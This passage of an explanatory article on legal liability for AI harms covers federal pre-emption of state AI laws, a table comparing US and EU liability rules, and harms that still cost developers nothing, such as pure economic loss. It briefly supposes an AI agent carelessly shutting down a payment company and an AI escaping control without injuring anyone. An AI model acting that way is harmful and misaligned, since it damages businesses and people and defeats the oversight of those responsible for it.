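Federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law, could have a larger effect, because nearly all American tort law is state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for draft legislation to override them. Neither the vote nor the order overrode state tort law. A federal statute that blocked only laws written for AI would stop states from adopting the Future of Life Institute's bill but leave ordinary negligence claims in place. If Congress also blocked negligence claims and put nothing in their place, developers would lose most of their financial reason to protect strangers.

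The table compares the main rules. What the defendant owns sets a further limit in every row.

| Rule | Who pays | Harms it covers | What the claimant must show | Limit on payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's consumer and nuisance claims | OpenAI, to the state | Misleading statements and danger to the public | An unfair practice or a public nuisance | $2,500 per violation and defendant, plus profits from misconduct |
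| American negligence law | Any company that was careless | Mainly injury, death and property damage | Lack of reasonable care | The loss, plus punitive damages for reckless conduct |
| American product liability, if AI is a product | Manufacturers and sellers | Mainly injury, death and property damage | A defect | The loss, plus punitive damages for reckless conduct |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, if a court applies it to AI | Whoever carries out the activity | Physical harm | That the activity caused the harm | The loss |
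| Revised EU directive | Manufacturers, importers and some others | Individuals' injuries, private property and data | A defect | The loss |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | The harms that each state's product law covers | A defect | No added cap |

### Harms that still cost a developer nothing

Some harm to strangers falls outside all of these rules, even when a victim can identify the developer and the developer can pay. The largest category may be financial loss without injury or property damage, which American negligence law usually does not compensate. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, California's highest court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income by suing for negligence. Courts bar such claims because a single accident can disrupt so many businesses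 that there would be no clear limit to the claims.

An AI accident could easily have the same effect. Suppose a developer carelessly lets an agent shut down a payment company. The company spends $5 million on repairs, and 100,000 shops lose $2,000 each while they can't take cards, for a total loss of $205 million. If the payment company recovers its repair costs and the shops recover nothing, the developer pays for about 2% of the harm.

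Developers also pay nothing to workers whose jobs AI replaces. If one developer's release makes a rival hurry and the rival then has an accident, the first developer pays nothing to the victims. If an AI escapes but harms nobody, its developer owes no damages, however dangerous the escape was. California's penalties could apply to such an escape, but they would not depend on how close it came to causing a disaster.

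Potential victims also spend money protecting themselves, a cost that the California Attorney General's complaint emphasises. If 10,000 hospitals each spent $50,000 on defences against AI agents, the total would be $500 million. A hospital that had never been attacked could not recover any of this money, because it would have no injury to sue over. Good defences would also reduce the number of successful attacks, and so the damages that developers owed.
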